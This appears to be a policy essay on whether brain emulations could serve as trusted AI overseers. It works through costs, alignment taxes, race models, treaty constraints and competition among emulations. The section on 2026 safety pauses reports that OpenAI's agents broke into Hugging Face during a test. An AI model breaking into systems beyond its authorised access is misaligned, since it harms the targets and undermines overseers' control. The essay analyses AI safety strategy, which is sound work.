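A ban on deletion would cost more still. *Can software suffer?*, a summary of Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation, asks when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what follows if an operator ends one copy while others keep running. A Gizmodo article on his ideas raises the possibility that emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can deal with the outside world. If that right ruled out long pauses, each copy would need 20,000 chips indefinitely. Even if rental costs halved every two years, this would cost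 a total of about $1 billion per copy. The thousand test copies in the oversight plan, which cost $80 million to run and delete, would cost about $1 trillion to keep running.

Storing each copy would be a much cheaper compromise. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, a saved state of two petabytes would cost about $480,000 a year, the same as running the emulation for 12 hours. Storage may not count as keeping someone alive, though, since a person who is never restarted has lost as much as one who has died.

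Emulated people would also need protection from their operators. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) counts one person as vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish that only the second can provide and is free to refuse. Emulations fit this definition closely because anyone with access to their computer can erase, alter or secretly copy them. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to give a frozen embryo a human life, on condition that one man can change the child's personality or kill the child by remote control. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everybody always acted justly, but wrong in a world of cruel people. Chomanski argues that whether creating emulations is permissible likewise depends on whether institutions can prevent abuse.

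Chomanski favours several competing institutions over one central authority, because an emulation with somewhere else to go is less vulnerable to any one operator. At this scale, that choice would be expensive. If a second data centre kept 20,000 chips free so that an emulation could move at any time, the cost of running that emulation would double to about $700 million a year. The high running cost does offer emulations some protection, since a thief who stole a saved copy would need 20,000 H100s to run it. That protection would weaken as chips improved, because the thief could keep the copy until running it became affordable.

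These limits would affect oversight most, because emulated overseers differ from living ones mainly in that copies of them can be tested and reset. Salamon thought emulated people would still have some advantages without these methods. They might care more about the distant future because they might live indefinitely, and they might take the risk of another radical change more seriously because they had already lived through one. An employer would pay $350 million a year to get those advantages from one overseer run without resets, compared with $400,000 for a living official.

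## Whether anyone could keep paying the penalty under competition

No company could run emulations for long if its rivals were free to use purpose-built AI, which is cheaper. To match the rivals' output, emulations would need more than 99.9% of the world's AI chips. A two-year lead might make up for a roughly 100-fold overhead, and a government could subsidise dozens of emulations but not a whole workforce of them. A worldwide moratorium on purpose-built AI would remove most of the competition. But one detailed draft of such a treaty would also restrict emulations and freeze the chip improvements that could make them affordable.

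### The penalty as an alignment tax

The EA Forum defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making AI aligned, compared with the cost of unaligned AI. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara include developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance in this tax. They say developers would have no reason to release an unaligned system if the tax were zero, but would have to choose between an unaligned system and no system if the tax were total, because an aligned system could then do nothing useful.

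The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to such a tax. People can pay it, either because somebody persuades them to or because competing groups all agree to. Or researchers can reduce it, by making existing AI methods easier to align or by improving methods that are already easy to align. Event-driven simulation, pruning and distillation are attempts to reduce the tax on emulations, but somebody would still have to pay whatever remained.

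In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, separates the performance tax (how much worse the aligned system performs), the development tax (the effort and money spent aligning it) and the time-to-deployment tax (the delay before it is ready). He measures the performance tax by the extra computing power needed to make up for the loss. If a developer has to run a model twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. Needing k times the computing power is therefore a tax of (k − 1) × 100%. On Redwood's figures, emulated work costs 6,700 times as much as AI work, a tax of about 670,000%.

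Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. AI systems that do alignment research don't compete for customers, so he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for them, depending on how much work there is to do.

In one of the two cases he considers, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1% of the new system's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Using emulated researchers with a 6,700-fold overhead would raise it to 67 times the budget.

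In the other case, alignment research has to find one lasting solution, and the question is whether humanity can raise the money in time. Suppose the solution takes 1,000 researcher-years, or two million hours. That would cost about $12 million with AI systems, $400 million with people and $80 billion with emulations. Governments that believed the danger was real could raise $80 billion, but they would need a reason to choose emulations over people, who would cost 0.5% as much.

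The development tax is easier to bear. The 2026 memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate puts the cost of equipment for scanning a human brain as fast as possible at around $10 billion, which several technology companies could afford. The delay is a more serious problem. Leike points out that time-to-deployment matters even for alignment research. If the research falls behind AI progress, developers have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate.

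### Competing on cost, date and performance

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a safety proposal can compete with rival systems. A system is cost-competitive if it is cheap to build or operate, date-competitive if developers can create it before its rivals or soon after, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals.

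Emulation does worst on cost. An emulation would perform roughly as well as the person copied, at one to five times the speed. That is good for work AI systems can't do but poor for work they already do better than people.

Researchers disagree about when human brain emulation will arrive and when the AI it would compete with will. Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades, and the methods are improving quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. He credits a polymer that swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, coloured protein labels that distinguish neurons, and a Google tool that proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. But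 at that rate, proofreading one cubic millimetre would take nearly 15,000 hours, and a human brain has about 1.2 million of them.

AI developers are working to much shorter schedules. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

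Many forecasters expect human-level AI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. If they are right, a well-funded emulation project might finish at about the same time. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

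The 2026 memo predicts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and before human brain emulation. It estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the science, a human emulation would still take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons need months to mature in the laboratory, the chemical preparation of a brain takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a person's brain. On this view, spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by about a week or two.

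How much each weakness matters depends on what decides the competition. Kokotajlo describes three futures:

- One project's AI improves so fast that it gains a decisive advantage. Whoever gets there first wins, and a rival system that was twice as capable at half the price but came 100 days later would lose. Emulation could win only by coming first.
- The economy fills up with billions of AI agents over several decades, and no one group dominates. The cheapest capable designs shape the future, so emulation's cost would rule it out.
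- Several powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and better strategy beats greater wealth. Leaders would pay almost anything for the best adviser, so cost would matter little. A trusted emulated adviser could be worth $350 million a year, but only if it gave better advice than the AI systems that the other factions used.

### The share of the world's chips that emulations would need

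A simple model shows what cost does to a strategy that relies on emulations for most of the world's thinking. Suppose an emulation gets 1/k as much work out of each chip as purpose-built AI does. If emulations run on a share x of all chips, they produce x/k units of work while rivals produce 1 − x. The two are equal when

x = k ÷ (1 + k).

The next table applies this to the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by mid-2026. Counting how many frontier AI instances could run on one emulation's chips gives an overhead of about 2,000 per chip. The 40,000 comes from the estimate that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour.

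| Overhead per chip (k) | Share of all chips emulations need to match rivals | Chips left for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 2.8 million |
| 100 | 99% | 307,000 |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 15,500 |
| 40,000 | 99.998% | 775 |

If emulations need 100 times as much compute as other AI to do the same thinking, a government that reserved half of all chips for them would get only 1% of the world's machine thinking from emulations. If they need 2,000 times as much, a rival could match them all with one medium-sized data centre.

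The share that emulations need also rises over time. If AI gained from better algorithms and emulations didn't, an overhead that started at 10 would triple every year, and the share would go from 91% to 99.6% in three years.

The model is crude, and it ignores several things:

- Emulations and AI systems can work together. A few emulations could direct a large number of AI systems, and the overhead would apply only to the emulations' part of the work.
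- Twice as much thinking is rarely twice as useful. Once a government has enough analysts, a rival's extra million may give it little advantage.
- Power also depends on factories, land, soldiers and laws, none of which run on chips.
- Some work needs a particular person, or can't be done by AI at any price.
- Many rivals may be harmless. If only a tenth of the purpose-built AI was dangerous, emulations would need to match only that tenth, which at k = 100 would still take 91% of all chips.
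- Chips differ. Emulations need memory most, so a world that built cheap memory for them could lower k.
- Anyone who tried to buy 99% of the world's chips would drive up the price long before succeeding.

The first two gaps matter most, and both favour using a few emulations in well-chosen positions. None of the gaps makes a plan viable if emulations have to do most of the work.

### What a race does to safety

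Salamon warned that an arms race rewards developers who drop safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that pressure.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

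When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its lead over the runner-up determines how much safety it can afford. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

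s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

So a leader facing a bitter enemy can take only as much precaution as its lead allows, while one facing a friendlier rival can take more. These are the model's chances of disaster when µ = 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability is worth the same as going from full precautions to none:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
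|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster becomes more likely with more enmity between teams, and also with more teams, except sometimes when each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, they found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Teams are unlikely to stay that ignorant in a race that involves emulation, because scanning a human brain in a year would need around 16,000 microscopes, and each emulation would need a data centre large enough for foreign intelligence services to notice.

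The model fits emulation imperfectly because it lets teams adjust their level of safety by small amounts. A partial emulation wouldn't work, or at least a developer couldn't trust its motives, so the developer has to accept the full overhead or choose a different method. When everyone's capability is known, the model gives a probability of (1 − e/µ)ⁿ that the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety, provided µ is at least e. With µ = 2 and e = 1, that is 25% for two teams and 3% for five.

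Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gains a team little. Salamon's hope that people could prepare safeguards for emulations in advance would help, since a precaution already in place wouldn't slow a team down during the race. But the compute that emulations need is an obstacle, because a team that switched to purpose-built AI would immediately get thousands of times as much work from its chips.

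### Paying with a lead, a subsidy or an agreement

A developer with a large enough lead could use emulations despite their overhead and still match its rivals. If the cost of a given level of AI ability falls 5- to 13-fold a year, as Gundlach's and Roodman's studies found, a rival two years behind pays 25 to 169 times as much as the leader for the same work. The leader could then match that rival using emulations with an overhead of the same size relative to its own best AI. In general, an overhead of k times requires a lead of log(k) ÷ log(a) years, where a is the factor by which the cost falls each year.

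By this measure, today's leads are short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That lead would make up for an overhead of 2 to 4 times. They think that if America and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Making up for an overhead of 6,700 times would require a lead of three and a half to five and a half years.

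The leader would also need a finished emulation when its lead began. If it spent its two-year lead building one, it would have no lead left to offset the extra compute needed to run it.

A subsidy would keep customers from switching, because the government would pay the difference. Running twenty emulations continuously at brain speed would cost $7 billion a year. A thousand would cost $350 billion a year, about as much as the five largest technology companies spend on capital in four and a half months. A million would cost $350 trillion a year, roughly three times the output of the world economy, and would need 20 billion chips.

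Taxing AI alone would not make emulations competitive, because companies would hire people instead. An hour's worth of AI work costs about $6, so a tax that raised its price 33-fold would bring it up to the wage of a senior professional, who would still cost a two-hundredth as much as an emulation. To make emulations the cheapest choice, a government would also have to tax human labour, which nobody is likely to propose.

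Agreement among developers could work better if it covered only part of the work. If every company had to use emulated people for the same fraction f of its work, none would lose customers to the others, and costs would rise by a factor of

1 + f(k − 1).

If an hour of emulated work costs 6,700 times as much as an hour of AI work (k = 6,700) and extra cost is limited to 10%, emulations can do about one part in 67,000 of the work (f). A company spending $600 million a year on 100 million hours of AI work could then afford about 1,500 emulated hours. That would cover a few hundred important decisions but almost no routine checking. With the hundredfold tax that Leike thought might be tolerable in alignment research, emulations could do about 1.5% of the work.

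Such an agreement lasts only if the companies can check on each other and no outsider is a serious competitor. Cheating would bring an unusually large advantage, since a company that secretly moved its emulated work to AI could do thousands of times as much for the same money. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, which lower the enmity between teams (e) and the number of teams (n) in their model.

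### A moratorium on purpose-built AI

If governments banned the development of more capable AI worldwide, emulations would compete mainly with people on the tasks that existing AI couldn't do. On those tasks, the overhead would be a factor of about 200 or less, instead of thousands. The 2026 memo gives a rough estimate of 1% for the chance that emulations would be useful and the world would also agree on a moratorium.

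MIRI, where Salamon and Shulman developed their argument for emulation, has published the draft treaty mentioned above. It would prohibit AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and require approval from US and Chinese inspectors for any others above 10²². Groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in declared, monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems, which they think could take decades.

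The treaty's rules would catch emulations in several ways:

- It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which an emulated person would do all day. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad.
- An emulation that needs 25,000 H100s is about 1,560 times over the size limit for unmonitored chips. Splitting it across small unmonitored groups would break the treaty, and probably wouldn't work either. If each group had the permitted connection of 25 gigabits per second, local wiring would have to eliminate more than 99% of the traffic between them.
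- Training includes any process that adjusts an AI's parameters by search or learning. Fitting a brain model to recordings would almost certainly count. If learning in the emulated synapses counted too, then at roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s an emulation would cross the monitoring threshold in six hours and reach the outright ban after 25 days of life.
- Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, because AI training needs fast connections and running a finished model mostly doesn't. An emulation needs them constantly, so this rule would stop it thinking at a useful speed.
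- Regulators could restrict connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

The treaty's technical body could exempt an activity its director considered safe, but the United States and China could each veto the exemption. The two countries would have to agree on whose brain to copy, who would control the computers, and how to tell a faithful emulation from a modified one. If its operators made an emulation more intelligent, it might become the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent.

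*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes that chips report how much computing they do to national authorities and an international agency, and that the agency set legal limits on both training and running AI. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, which would keep the danger from AI roughly constant. An emulation couldn't reduce its computing needs to match, because it has a fixed brain to reproduce.

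The MIRI treaty would leave emulations competing with existing AI, because it lets people keep using models trained before it took effect. Emulations would still cost thousands of times as much as those models on any task the models can do. The treaty also bans research into more efficient AI chips. At the two-year pace of improvement, emulated work would match a $200 wage in about 2041. If chip designs stopped improving, that might never happen, and emulated work would keep costing about 200 times as much as human work unless manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the same chips.

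Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An emulation project would therefore be easy to detect, while a violation using existing AI might not be. In an hour, 100 hidden chips running an existing AI model could do 200 hours of expert work, the same amount as 200 emulations on four million chips.

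Time would be the biggest obstacle. The estimate of a year or so to build an emulation assumes that AGI does the science, but the MIRI treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate research. Human scientists would therefore have to build the emulation, which would take decades on Schons's estimate. If a moratorium has a constant chance of collapsing each month, as in the memo's model, the chance that it survives T years is e^(−T/L), where L is its average lifetime.

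| Average lifetime of the moratorium | Chance it outlasts a 1-year project | Chance it outlasts a 20-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 37% |
| 50 years | 98% | 67% |

A long enough moratorium would remove much of the reason for speed. Given decades, living researchers could do the slow, sequential thinking that Salamon hoped fast emulations would do during a four-year lead, for 1/200 of the price. Emulations would still be useful for work that depends on copying and restoring one trusted person, such as the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed, and they might help to enforce the treaty.

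### What developers gave up for safety in 2026

In 2026 leading AI companies accepted delays for safety that would have seemed large a few years earlier, though they were small compared with an emulation's overhead. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

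A delay can be converted into an overhead in the same way as a lead. If AI gets 5 to 13 times cheaper a year, a two-week pause sets a developer's efficiency back 6% to 10% relative to rivals who keep going. That is close to the 10% that Leike thought a market might not tolerate, but the company bears the loss once rather than every hour. OpenAI has given up much more on the activities it stopped altogether, because a paused system does no work. It presented those pauses as temporary while it improved its safeguards, whereas a developer that relied on emulations would bear the overhead for as long as it used them.

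Anthropic became less willing to pause on its own. In February it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have before developing more capable models. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader likewise gives up precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic said it still paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer.

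Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an extra year or two before AI becomes much more powerful. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

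For a single company, falling one year behind would be equivalent to an overhead of 5 to 13, and falling two years behind would be equivalent to one of 25 to 169. Amodei wants developers to slow down together so that none of them loses ground. His proposal is the boldest from the head of a leading AI company, yet the delay would be equivalent to an overhead of only about a thousandth to a fortieth of emulation's current 6,700. It would also be far shorter than emulation researchers need. An extra two years would help people make purpose-built AI safer, but it wouldn't produce a human emulation unless one was already nearly finished.

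The pauses suggest that companies accept larger costs after a frightening incident. If a much worse accident persuaded governments that nobody could align purpose-built AI, they might pay a hundredfold or thousandfold premium for something they trusted more. That would help emulation only if the technology was ready by then.

### Competition among emulations

Even if a moratorium removed purpose-built AI, emulations would compete with one another. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which employers can copy an emulated worker whenever the wage is higher than the cost of running another copy. New copies then compete for jobs until wages fall to the running cost. At $40,000 an hour, no ordinary job pays enough to start this process, so the high cost protects emulated people from one of the worst outcomes of emulation.

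The protection would disappear as emulations became cheaper. Salamon cites Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution," which describes a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally come with them. Kokotajlo describes the worry as an economy full of efficient, self-copying workers who spend no time on art, philosophy or leisure. It would be as productive as its owners could make it but would lack nearly everything people value for its own sake.

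High running costs would also encourage operators to trim emulations. Because memory determines the price, deleting a tenth of a person's synapses would save about $4,000 an hour, as much as the wages of 20 senior professionals. The obvious synapses to delete are those that support music, play, sex or old friendships and contribute nothing to the job. Operators would also want to cut sleep and free time, which more than quadruple the cost of each working hour. Each of these cuts would remove some of what made the emulation seem safer than a machine.

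The more the trimmed versions saved, the faster they would spread. If one started with 1% of the market and its share relative to ordinary emulations grew by 5% every quarter, it would take more than 23 years to reach half the market. If its relative share doubled every quarter, it would take less than two years. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI in general. Competition takes time to strip out what people value, so he hopes for a race short enough to prevent that but long enough for developers to align their systems.

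Operators could agree not to trim emulations, and copies of one person might find it easier than strangers to keep such an agreement. But Salamon also warned that a clan of copies could take over, and she listed totalitarianism, human extinction and an uncontrolled explosion in AI capability among the states from which the world might never recover. A government could avoid putting one clan in charge by licensing several competing operators, but this would bring back the pressure to cut costs. Its inspectors would also need a test to distinguish a whole person from a trimmed one, and nobody has devised one yet.
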